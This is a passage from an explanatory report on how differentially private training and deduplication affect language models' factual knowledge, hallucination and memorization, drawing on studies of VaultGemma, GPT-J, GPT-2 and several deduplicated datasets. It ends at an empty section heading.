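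However, the difference in training tokens may mean that the published comparison understates the loss. VaultGemma processed 53 trillion tokens, about 26 times as many as Gemma 3 1B, and still did worse. An otherwise identical model trained on the same tokens without privacy protection might do better than Gemma 3 1B.

These differences make any exact estimate of the knowledge lost to private training unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain the whole loss. A 72% drop on TriviaQA is very large for two models of the same size, and VaultGemma's factual precision is also lower than that of three ordinary models with different sizes and training data.

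### Is the loss greatest for rare facts?

The theory predicts that VaultGemma's accuracy will fall furthest behind an ordinary model's on facts that appear between a handful and a few hundred times in the training data. Neither model would know much about rarer facts, and both should do well on facts that appear many thousands of times. Existing benchmarks can't confirm this because they average over facts of every frequency, and no published test appears to sort VaultGemma's answers by how often the training data states each fact.

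The FactScore results are only weak evidence on whether private training loses more knowledge about obscure subjects. Randomly chosen Wikipedia articles tend to cover such subjects, and every model scored lowest on them. But VaultGemma's relative loss against Gemma 3 was about the same on these articles as on AI articles, at 17%. Either the loss is not concentrated on obscure subjects, or Gemma 3 scored too low on them for a larger loss to show.

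The closest experiment measures leakage instead of knowledge. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, each between one and 50 times. They gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether it produced that address or number. With non-private fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of the items that appeared ten times. Gemma 3 1B reached that level only at 50 copies, and VaultGemma never reached it.

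VaultGemma thus seems to learn arbitrary details more slowly, even when the new training has no privacy protection. It may be a weaker model that needs more training, or the shared learning rate may have suited it less well. Either way, the experiment tested details added after pretraining, so it doesn't show which facts VaultGemma learned from its original 13 trillion tokens.

Researchers could test this directly by counting the documents that support each TriviaQA answer, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B at each frequency level. Google has not published the training data, but the counts could come from a public web collection, since such collections cover mostly the same facts.

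The test would still rest on a single private model. In the June 2026 conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but the only private pretraining it mentions is VaultGemma's. No newer or larger privately pretrained language model seems to have appeared, so nobody has yet measured whether the loss of factual knowledge shrinks as private models grow.

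## Does private fine-tuning make a model invent facts?

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a language model privately. A hospital or law firm is more likely to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of the organisation's own documents. DP then protects only those documents, and the model starts with everything it learned in ordinary pretraining. Ramesh and colleagues tested how private fine-tuning affects factual accuracy. Their privately fine-tuned models made fewer correct claims than ordinarily fine-tuned models and about as many false ones, so a smaller share of their claims was correct.

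### Learning about new subjects

The test needed documents the model did not already know. Ramesh and colleagues chose GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, because its pretraining data is public and contains nothing from after 2020. They fine-tuned it on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 355 were the AI and science articles they also used to test VaultGemma, most of which GPT-J could not have seen in pretraining. They added 20,000 random articles, which GPT-J had probably seen before, because DP-SGD needs large batches.

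The AI articles overlap on purpose. Three of them mention DeepSeek, for example, so even a private model had a chance to learn something about it.

Each fine-tuned model then wrote several articles for every title. One baseline was GPT-J without any fine-tuning. The other was fine-tuned without DP on older articles only, so it had learned to write Wikipedia articles but had not been trained on the new ones. The table gives the average FactScore in percent.

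| Model | AI articles | 95% interval | Science articles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 33.2–42.0 | 56.1 | 52.6–59.5 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 29.2–38.2 | 53.6 | 50.1–57.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 27.3–35.7 | 53.5 | 50.1–57.1 |
| Older articles only, without DP | 30.3 | 26.3–34.4 | 52.6 | 49.0–56.1 |
| No fine-tuning | 32.9 | 28.4–37.5 | 52.1 | 48.9–55.0 |

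The intervals are for averages that weight every title equally, and these averages differ from the scores shown by at most 0.2 points. The intervals overlap a good deal, partly because some titles are much harder than others. Every model wrote about the same titles, so direct comparisons between models are more sensitive. When the researchers treated each text as a separate observation, both private models were significantly worse than the non-private one on both sets. That test overstates the certainty because several texts share each title. In a second test, which compared only the worst text for each title, the difference at ε = 16 on AI articles was no longer significant (p = 0.079).

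The result also depends somewhat on which model checks the claims. When a small DeepSeek model judged the claims, the private models trailed by only one or two points on science articles at the standard setting. The gap almost disappeared when the models wrote with more randomness.

Comparing each model with the baseline trained on older articles shows how much it gained from the new ones. On AI articles, the model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 7.4 points higher than the baseline. The model at ε = 16 achieved about half of this gain, and the model at ε = 8 less than a fifth. On science articles, both achieved a little over a quarter of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. At ε = 8, the AI score was below that of GPT-J without fine-tuning. The baseline also scored below GPT-J, although it had no privacy protection, so noise can't be the only reason for the drop.

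The privacy guarantee itself hardly limits what a model can learn at these settings. At ε = 16, adding one record can make an outcome almost nine million times as likely, so a model could in principle learn most facts from a single record. DP-SGD and how the researchers configured it must therefore account for most of the missing gain.

### Fewer true claims

Ramesh and colleagues' counts show that private models made fewer supported claims, with little or no increase in unsupported ones. This is a narrower result than their conclusion that private models state incorrect things instead of leaving out what they failed to learn. They sorted the claims about each subject into groups with the same meaning. On AI articles, the number of supported groups fell from 1,198 for the non-private model to 1,103 at ε = 16 and 1,019 at ε = 8, while the number of unsupported groups rose from 1,992 to 2,002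 and then 2,011. On science articles, the private models produced fewer groups of both kinds, but the supported ones fell more.

The private models also wrote slightly less, about 80 words per AI article instead of 87. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, had looked for such changes in length, grammar and vocabulary in five privately fine-tuned models. The seven-word difference here is too small for the private models to have avoided many mistakes by saying less. An article would contain about as many false statements as before, but fewer true ones.

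The false statements could be elaborate. The non-private model described AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, as software for generating molecular structures, which is wrong but in the right field. At ε = 16, the model described it as a first-person shooter with two types of enemies, and at ε = 8, as a free-to-play 2D game.

Several of these inventions recurred from one text to the next, but this is weak evidence for Ramesh and colleagues' view that private training systematically shifts models towards particular false claims. On science articles, 28% of the groups of unsupported claims recurred at ε = 8 and 23% without DP, but 27% recurred for the baseline that never saw the new articles. The models also generated text with little randomness, so they would tend to repeat the same guess about an unfamiliar name.

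Five computer science students checked some of the claims by hand. They read texts on 30 AI subjects. For 15 of these subjects, both the non-private model and the model at ε = 16 had FactScores of at least 50%, and for the other 15, both scored below 50%. On the higher-scoring subjects, the students judged 51% of the non-private model's claims to be true and 43% of the private model's. On the lower-scoring subjects, the figures were 18% and 17%.

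The difference was larger when the students judged whether the original article supported each claim. The share of supported claims fell from 54% to 32% in the better texts and from 19% to 9% in the worse texts. At least 11% of the private model's claims in the better texts must therefore have been true but absent from the article. The private model apparently relied more on general knowledge and less on the new articles. Ramesh and colleagues' definition of hallucination can include true claims that the fine-tuning data doesn't support, so their hallucination rates may include true claims as well as false ones.

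### Differences between the training runs

The runs differed in more than privacy. The non-private model trained for 15 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of eight, and the private models trained for 20 epochs in batches of 4,096. The non-private model therefore received 384 times as many updates as each private model. If each article supplied one training sequence, the non-private model received about 38,000 updates and each private model about 100. All the models used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. The private runs gave these matrices sixteen times as much weight as the non-private run did, to make up for weaker learning.

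Private training needs large batches, so privacy accounts for part of this difference. A non-private run with the same large batches and small number of updates would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from clipping and noise.

Another experiment suggests that the long non-private run had its own drawbacks. The researchers fine-tuned the models only on older articles and then asked about the new subjects, and the private models did better. On science titles they scored 53.8% at ε = 16 and 52.6% at ε = 8, against 49.0% without DP. On AI titles they led by four to five points. Some of these averages are too high to be consistent with the quartiles reported beside them, so the exact differences are doubtful, but the medians also favour the private models. Private fine-tuning does not seem to make a model more likely to invent answers when the training data contains none.

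Private fine-tuning also had little effect on GPT-J's accuracy on topics from its pretraining data. On 250 older articles from that data that were not used in fine-tuning, the average FactScore was 29.7% without fine-tuning, 30.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 29.5% at ε = 16 and 30.6% at ε = 8. This is a clear advantage over private pretraining, since VaultGemma, which was pretrained privately, scored lower than ordinary models on the same articles. A hospital that privately fine-tunes an ordinary model may gain little from its own records, but the fine-tuning probably won't make the model less accurate on general medical topics.

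### Why perplexity misses false claims

Developers often judge private models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. In the GPT-J experiment, the private model at ε = 16 often had lower average perplexity on a science subject than the non-private model, yet its FactScores were lower overall. Many individual texts also combined low perplexity with a low FactScore. A false statement such as "AlphaEvolve is a first-person shooter" is easy to predict once the model has started to describe a game.

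Perplexity weights every token equally, but the truth of a sentence may depend on a single token. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, one of which gives the bookkeeper's birthday. One model gives the correct date a probability of 50%, and another gives it 0.5%. If the second model gives each of the other 19 tokens 1.28 times the probability that the first does, it has the lower perplexity on the sentence, even though it gives the correct date a hundredth of the probability.

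*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence distorts the comparison further. In its example, a model answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence. By the paper's formula, a model that is right 70% of the time but always 99% confident has a perplexity of 4.0. A model that is right only 60% of the time, with 60% confidence, has a perplexity of about 2.0 and looks much better.

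In a long text, an error can have almost no effect on perplexity. Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B to copy a row of zeros that ended in a single 1. As the row grew longer, the model became very unlikely to copy the 1, but its perplexity moved closer to its perplexity for a row of only zeros.

Perplexity can easily make private training look beneficial. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports a small clinical experiment that fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, a very small language model, on 300 short sentences from patient records. On general text, the non-private model had a perplexity of about 180, compared with 119–122 for the private models. The non-private model had overfitted the narrow, repetitive sentences and lost some of its general ability, while the noise added in private training prevented this in the other models. The paper concludes that privacy and usefulness can improve together when the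 fine-tuning data is narrow, as it often is in clinical and legal work. But perplexity on general text doesn't measure whether a model learned anything correct from the records.

That question matters for proposals to let hospitals share synthetic records instead of real ones. Ramesh, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examine private synthetic text for such uses in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*. A synthetic record should not reveal a real patient's diagnosis, but it should give the correct usual dose of a common drug. The Wikipedia results suggest that fluent text is not evidence that the dose is correct.

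### Does noise flatten a model's predictions?

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that DP noise causes the extra hallucination by flattening this distribution, which moves probability from the correct continuation to many incorrect ones.

The researchers first simulated the effect in a bigram model, the kind of model that Miao and Kearns had made hallucinate less by repeating training statements. Each statement named one of 40 people, one of 25 foods and one of 25 places, which allows 25,000 combinations. They declared 2,000 of these true and drew 200 training statements from them, some more often than others. The model counted how often each item followed another and generated 3,000 new statements from those counts. Repeating some training statements reduced the share of false output modestly and unevenly.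 Adding Laplace noise to every count, with negative results set to zero, raised that share steadily as the noise grew.

In this simulation, most of the damage probably comes from pairs that never occurred. With only 200 statements, at least 800 of the 1,000 possible pairs of a person and a food are empty. One statement affects three counts, so at ε = 8 the noise has a typical size of 3/8. Setting negative values to zero leaves each empty pair with an average count of about 0.19. The empty pairs therefore gain at least 150 imaginary observations, compared with 200 real ones.

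Differential privacy does not require creating false statements, since the stability-based histogram adds none of its own. The simulation therefore shows how one way of adding noise can create them. DP-SGD adds noise to gradients instead of counts, so its effect on a language model needs separate evidence.

The researchers measured how widely each GPT-J model spread its probability over the next token. One measure was the size of the smallest set of tokens that together had 90% of the probability. The other was the effective vocabulary size, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. If a model spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, the first measure would be 329 and the second 365. Both were higher for the private models than for the non-private one, and higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 16.

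On the new articles, the private models' flatter distributions are partly a sign of weaker learning. The non-private model had trained on those texts for 15 epochs, so its predictions there should be more confident. But the private models also had flatter distributions on older articles that none of the fine-tuning runs included, and the FactScores there hardly changed, so flattening alone is not enough to produce more false claims.

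If a distribution becomes flatter but keeps its tokens in the same order, the most likely token doesn't change, so it matters which tokens gain probability. Ramesh and colleagues compared the sets of tokens that held 90% of the probability in the private and non-private models. At ε = 16, the sets overlapped by about 71% on older articles and 62% on new ones, with almost the same figures at ε = 8. They conclude that noise preserves the order for familiar facts and shifts probability to wrong answers for new ones. However, the overlap doesn't measure the order directly, and the lower figure for new articles could also mean that the non-private model had learned the correct continuations while the private one had not.

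The researchers also tried a method that puts less noise on the parameters it identifies as important, but the FactScores stayed within about a point of those for standard DP-SGD. They found a gap in the method's privacy proof as well.

Related work on generation suggests something similar. *PEARL* (2026) applies privacy protection when a model writes its answer from retrieved documents, and finds that the model hallucinates more as those documents conflict more with its own knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues report that *PEARL* attributes this to a similar flattening.

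Studies of privately trained classifiers found overconfidence, the opposite of flattening. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At ε = 8, the private model was right 82.8% of the time, but its average confidence differed from its accuracy by 16.6 percentage points because it was almost certain of nearly every answer. The non-private model was right 86.4% of the time, with a gap of 7.0 points. When the researchers removed clipping but kept the noise, the gap shrank greatly, so clipping seems to be the main cause.

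*On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) had proposed a different form of clipping as a remedy, but this clipping made almost no difference in the tests on text. Zhang and colleagues got better results by setting aside a tenth of the data and using it to learn a single number by which to divide the model's scores. This halved the gap to 8.5 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. It did not weaken the privacy guarantee, because each record was used in only one of the two stages. Calibration remains a problem for newer methods. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that every private method it tested on handwritten digits had a higher calibration error than ordinary training.

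Classifiers can become overconfident while language models' probability distributions become flatter, because flatness and poor calibration are different properties. For example, a model that never learned the bookkeeper's birthday should spread its probability over all 365 dates. Ramesh and colleagues measured how spread out GPT-J's probabilities were, but not whether they matched its accuracy, so their results don't establish that private fine-tuning makes language models badly calibrated.

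### Sixty copies and no learning

To find out how often a fact must recur, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capital or currency of an imaginary country. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per epoch for 15 epochs, with five facts at each frequency. They counted a frequency as sufficient if the model gave the correct answers an average probability of at least 50%.

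Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 copies of a fact to learn it, and at ε = 13 and ε = 6 it learned nothing, even with 60 copies. A second GPT-2, trained from random parameters to imitate pretraining, needed 30 copies at ε = 1,311 and learned nothing at any stricter setting.

For the pretrained model at ε = 1,311, one sentence in the paper gives the threshold as 30 copies and another gives it as 7. The lower figure is more plausible because the paper directly compares it with the 30 copies that the randomly initialised model needed, and the appendix also describes the pretrained model as learning at lower frequencies.

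These thresholds are far above the theoretical minimum. Copies are counted per epoch because each epoch reuses the same records and the privacy accounting covers all 15 epochs. Even if all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens were equally likely answers, the guarantee at ε = 6.4 (the exact value for the strictest setting) would require only two copies. The stability-based histogram would also have a threshold of about two, so DP-SGD failed with thirty times as many copies as a counting program would need.

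The small dataset probably explains much of this failure. It had 580 records, and the batch size was 64. At the strictest setting, the noise multiplier was 1, so the noise-batch ratio was 1/64, about 13,000 times VaultGemma's. If the researchers used the smallest GPT-2, with about 85 million trainable parameters, the length of the noise vector in each averaged update was more than 100 times the clipping limit, compared with about 0.04 times for VaultGemma.

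By the rough arithmetic used earlier for VaultGemma, 60 copies of the fact could push the model up to 900 times the clipping limit in one direction over the whole run, while the noise in that direction would typically reach only about 12 times the limit. The fact's signal was therefore probably strong enough. More likely, the noise disrupted so many other parameters that the model could no longer use what it had learned.

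A larger dataset would help with that. Batches could grow in proportion to the data at about the same privacy level, and the additional text would give the model a clear signal in directions that otherwise contain only noise. The thresholds from this experiment are a reason for caution when training privately on a few hundred records, but a poor guide to how many copies a hospital with a million records would need.

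### Different memories at the same ε

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Privacy Variance* that a larger model can learn repeated facts at ε = 8. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on profiles of invented authors and then asked it what genre each author writes in. One version of the dataset included paraphrases that made it four times as large, so each author's genre appeared in several wordings. The researchers tried 60 combinations of batch size, number of updates and learning rate, adjusting the noise to give the same ε each time.

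They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in test error. Some of these named the correct genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others did so for very few. Genres are easier to get right than the capitals of imaginary countries, because there are few of them and an author's other details may give a hint. Even so, the result shows that DP-SGD does not always cause the failure seen in GPT-2 at ε = 13.

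Higher learning rates, more updates and larger batches all increased memorization, and the learning rate had the strongest effect. For a fixed amount of computation, however, larger batches with fewer updates led to less memorization. The private GPT-J models were trained this way, with batches of 4,096 and perhaps 100 updates, so other settings might have taught them more of the new articles at the same ε.

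Hu and colleagues saw similar variation when they fine-tuned GPT-2 models on company emails containing phone numbers and other contact details. The variation grew with model size, dataset size and ε. Test error was almost uncorrelated with memorization (−0.05). Two private models can therefore have the same ε and predict text equally well, yet differ greatly in how many specific facts they have memorized.

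A developer who wants a model to know more rare facts can choose settings that bring the model closer to the limit ε sets. Those settings would also make the model more likely to repeat phone numbers, because DP-SGD treats a novelist's genre and an employee's phone number the same way.

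## Does deduplication also cost rare knowledge?

Deduplication can make a model lose rare facts, but mostly different ones from those lost under differential privacy (DP). DP limits what a model learns from a record it sees once. Deduplication keeps that record and removes extra copies of other text, so the record makes up a larger share of the dataset. The facts at risk from deduplication are those a model would have learned only because many sites copied the same text.

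### A dataset before and after

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pages. One is the newsletter with the bookkeeper's birthday. Forty are copies of a press release that gives the birthday of the gardening club's founder. Ten are separately written articles that each mention the mayor's birthday. Five hundred are copies of one cookie notice, and the remaining 449 are all different. Deduplication leaves 462 pages.

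If training is limited to 10,000 page readings, the model goes through the original dataset ten times or the smaller one almost 22 times.

| Fact | Pages before | Pages after | Readings before | Readings after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper's birthday | 1 | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| Founder's birthday | 40 | 1 | 400 | 22 |
| Mayor's birthday | 10 | 10 | 100 | 216 |

The model reads the newsletter more often because the cookie notice no longer takes up half of the training. It also returns to the newsletter every 462 pages instead of every 1,000, so it has less time to forget the date between readings. But this gain depends on the trainer using the saved computation for more passes. If training stops after a single pass, the model reads the newsletter once with or without deduplication, and deduplication cuts its readings of the founder's birthday from 40 to one.

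### Less copying from the training data

The case for deduplication as a privacy measure comes from experiments in 2021 and 2022 on models that are small by today's standards. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations more than 61,000 times in C4. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, one with repeated stretches of at least 50 tokens removed and the other with near-duplicate pages removed.

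When the models wrote without a prompt, 1.9% of the original model's tokens belonged to passages of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data, compared with 0.14% and 0.19% for the deduplicated models. Overall, the deduplicated models also predicted new text at least as well, with perplexity up to 10% lower in some tests. They did worse on test passages that had near-copies in the original training data. That is desirable for privacy, but in the same way, a model can lose a fact it knew only from copied text. Lee and colleagues did not study such drawbacks, though they noted that answering questions from memory requires memorization.

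Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a passage present ten times in the training data appeared in generated text about 1,000 times as often as a passage present once. They also found that the methods attackers use to pick out memorized passages from a model's output did little better than chance on passages that occurred only once in the training data. A model trained on deduplicated C4 produced about one-twentieth as much training text as one trained on the original.

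These results concern long passages that a model copies from its training data unprompted. A model that rarely does this may still give the bookkeeper's birthday to a user who asks for it.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the same C4 models the beginnings of training passages, which is a more demanding test. For passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data, removing exact repeats cut the share that the model completed word for word from 3.6% to 1.2%. Deduplication did not help for passages with more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspect that the filters missed many near-copies of the most repeated text.

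### Near-copies and the facts in them

Later work supports that suspicion. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted invented 100-token passages in training data, together with altered copies. They measured how reliably an attacker could tell that a passage had been in the data, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A copy with ten random tokens replaced counted as 0.60 of an exact copy for Gemma 2B and 0.65 for GPT-Neo 1.3B. With half the tokens replaced, a copy still counted as 0.13 to 0.19.

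Such near-copies are common in SlimPajama, a dataset whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. Shilov and colleagues selected passages with about 1,000 exact copies and estimated that each had roughly 4,000 further copies within 14 edits. Removing repeated 50-token stretches, as is usual, would still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits. They chose heavily repeated passages, so these numbers are weak evidence about ordinary text. But *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) also notes that near-duplicates and paraphrased templates survive aggressive deduplication.

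A stricter filter would remove more near-copies, but the few words that differ between them may contain the facts. Shilov and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow almost the same template and differ in the name and a few details. Lee and colleagues found that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 and Wikipedia was computer-generated and identical except for details such as names, dates and products.

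Suppose the gardening club gives each member a web page built from one template, with only the name and birthday changed. A filter that treats pages at least 75% alike as duplicates may keep one member's page and delete all the others, even though each deleted birthday appeared only once in the data. Near deduplication can therefore remove rare facts, whereas exact deduplication of whole pages keeps at least one copy of every distinct page.

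Some filters are designed to ignore such details. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that replaces dates, prices and other numbers with placeholders before it compares passages. This catches templates, but it also treats two passages that differ only in a date as copies.

### Why different wordings teach more

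Losing 39 copies of a press release harms a model's recall of the founder's birthday less than losing 39 independent mentions of it. In every copy, the same words come before the date, so the model can learn to predict the date from those exact words. That is enough to recite the press release but may not help when a user words the question differently. If ten writers state the birthday differently, their sentences share little besides the name and the date, so linking the two improves the model's predictions on all ten pages.

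A model also stops learning from exact copies sooner than from paraphrases. Once it predicts a passage well, another copy produces only a small gradient. It still predicts parts of a paraphrase badly, and some of that error may come from the date.

Chang and colleagues' experiment with invented passages supports this explanation, because OLMo forgot facts faster after training on repeated identical text than after training on paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues' results also fit. A paraphrase contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 as much as an exact copy to memorization of a particular passage, and paraphrases that shared more word sequences with the original contributed more. Their experiment did not test whether the model learned the facts in the passages.

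The best training data for rare knowledge would state each fact in many different wordings, with few copies of each. Deduplication can remove the extra copies, but it cannot create new wordings for a fact that one author wrote down once.

### When removing every copy makes a model worse

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) worked with 96 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive. Their model clearly improved when they removed near-duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. They had first removed near-duplicates across all the snapshots, expecting more deduplication to give better models. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left four trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of this text was hardly better than one trained without deduplication.

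To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text that the first method had kept and another on the text it had removed, after deduplicating the removed text separately. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. They suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

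A page that nobody has copied may be an old newsletter or junk, and deduplication raises the share of both in the training data. The tests in this study mostly measured common sense and reasoning, with some school and exam knowledge. The results show that the average quality of the text fell, but they don't show whether the model lost particular facts.

The successor dataset, *FineWeb2* (2025), restores some of the repetition. Its developers remove near-duplicates within each language but record how many copies each page had. They then measure how often their quality filters reject pages with each copy count. Pages in the group with the lowest rejection rate appear ten times in training, those in groups with an above-average rate appear once, and the rest fall in between. In French, both unique pages and the most heavily copied ones had above-average rejection rates, so they appear once.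 This upsampling generally improved the models, even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, offers similar weights, which rise with the number of copies but are capped for very large clusters. Such schemes would restore some readings of the founder's press release. They would not help the newsletter, which may get a tenth as many readings as a moderately copied page.

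Other developers still remove most copies. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the open model's developers first deleted exact copies within each web snapshot, which removed 24% of the pages, and then across all snapshots, which removed 43% of the rest, or about 57% in total. They then removed near-duplicate pages and, finally, repeated stretches of 500 bytes, roughly 80 to 100 English words.

This last step can remove a passage altogether. The developers split the data into 56 parts, and where a stretch recurs within a part, the procedure generally deletes every occurrence instead of keeping one. Wang and colleagues give a formula for what survives such a procedure. If C copies land at random in N parts, the expected number left is

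C × (1 − 1/N)^(C−1).

With 56 parts, a passage on two pages loses both copies only about 2% of the time. A passage on 500 otherwise different pages keeps an average of 0.06 copies, so it usually disappears completely. Most passages repeated that often are cookie notices and menus. But a widely quoted paragraph that states a fact would disappear too, and the model could then learn the fact only from pages that word it differently.

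### Measured effects on factual recall

Wang and colleagues at Tencent also tested how many copies are worth keeping. They trained models with 30 billion parameters on differently deduplicated versions of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using 295 billion tokens for each model. Two of their tests, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, measure factual recall. Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into Google. The last three rows of the table start from the version without near-duplicate pages.

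| Treatment | Tokens left (trillions) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 | 25.9% | 78.8% |
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 1.01 | 27.7% | 77.9% |
| One copy of each repeated passage kept | 0.80 | 24.3% | 77.4% |
| Repeats removed within separate parts | 0.94 | 28.7% | 78.1% |
| Adjustable number of copies kept | 0.91 | 28.1% | 78.9% |

The adjustable method keeps most copies of short, uncommon passages and few copies of long or very common ones. By its formula, it keeps all three copies of a 128-character sentence that occurs three times, ten copies if the sentence occurs 33 times, and one copy if it occurs 200 times. Wang and colleagues had sampled the repeated text and found that very common passages were mainly templates, notices and advertisements, while passages with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted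 articles.

Keeping a single copy of every repeated passage lowered the score on Natural Questions by 3.3 percentage points, compared with removing only near-duplicate pages. The adjustable method avoided this loss. But keeping a single copy raised scores on school mathematics (from 29.7% to 34.4%) and on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions (from 57.7% to 60.2%). Strict deduplication may therefore reduce factual recall while improving other abilities, and an average over many tests would hide that.

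The evidence is weak, however. Each treatment has one score per test with no margin of error, and the differences on TriviaQA are small. The models also scored above 50% on a Chinese exam, where random guessing would score 25%, although FineWeb-Edu is an English collection. So they may have started from models already trained on other text, in which case much of their factual knowledge didn't depend on the deduplication.

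The scores also don't show whether performance fell most on rare facts. Testing that would require counting the pages that support each answer before and after deduplication.

One medical study separates rare cases from common ones, though it tests recognition instead of recall. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) compares two models trained to find disease names in text, one of them on deduplicated data. Deduplication raised the overall score by 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. For rare diseases the gain was 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.028 to 0.041, so the true effect could be a small benefit or a small loss.

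Repeated sentences can also be worth keeping in hospital notes, where doctors often copy earlier findings because they are still true. In *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2023) trained a program to tell medically relevant repeats from legal phrases and other standard text. Removing repeats within a note and irrelevant repeats between notes shortened the data by only 1.6%. Removing all repeats shortened it by 41%, so most of the repeated text contained medical information. Neither method harmed a model's ability to classify patients as smokers or non-smokers, but that task doesn't require the model to remember any patient.

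### Repeated text in a private model

VaultGemma's guarantee counts each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate unit, so copies that remain in the data get only group protection. Google's test found no memorization, but it would have included few heavily repeated passages.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) looked for memorization of repeated text, where the differential privacy guarantee is weakest. They chose 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection, excluding internally repetitive passages and those whose opening has more than one continuation in the Pile. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of each passage and compared its output with the next 50.

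| Model | Completed exactly | Completed with under 10% changed |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma completes passages exactly about 30% less often than Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but is twice as large. It also does so much less often than Llama 3.2 1B, which is about the same size but was trained on different data. When Diwan and colleagues allowed five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%. These results don't contradict Google's result or violate VaultGemma's privacy guarantee.

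The 7.6% is an imprecise measure of memorization because the researchers could not check which passages were in Google's unpublished training data, and some completions may be good guesses. In Carlini and colleagues' earlier study, GPT-2 completed about 6% of the test passages from the Pile, although it was trained on other data. Most of the passages it completed were number sequences, common phrases and similar text. GPT-Neo, a model of similar size trained on the Pile, completed 40%. Diwan and colleagues' selection rules should have removed many easy passages, but the researchers had no comparison model known not to have been trained on the rest.

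At least one of VaultGemma's completions can't be a guess. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code computed from a file, the model produced the correct second half out of about 10²⁴ possibilities. At VaultGemma's privacy level, a model would have less than a 1% chance of learning such a code even from ten copies, so this one probably appeared in more than ten training sequences.

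Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts that asked for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the answers matched real people whose details were publicly available. The researchers could not confirm that the model had memorized those details because they did not have the training data.

Thorough deduplication before private training would bring more of this text under the full guarantee, but it would also keep the model from reliably learning some facts. With ε = 2 and each page as one record, forty copies of the press release would let a private model learn the founder's birthday with near certainty. If only one copy remains, the founder's birthday has the same 2% ceiling as the bookkeeper's. The mayor's birthday stays learnable because the ten articles are still ten records.

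## Can training protect personal facts and still learn other rare ones?

A chemistry paper may be the only document that gives the melting point of an obscure compound, and a forum post may be the only one that gives a woman's home address. Standard differential privacy protects both documents equally, so at a strict ε a model can't reliably learn either fact. Most people would want a model to learn the melting point but not the address. Both facts are rare, so a developer who wants that outcome needs something other than rarity to identify sensitive text.

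### Public pretraining, private fine-tuning

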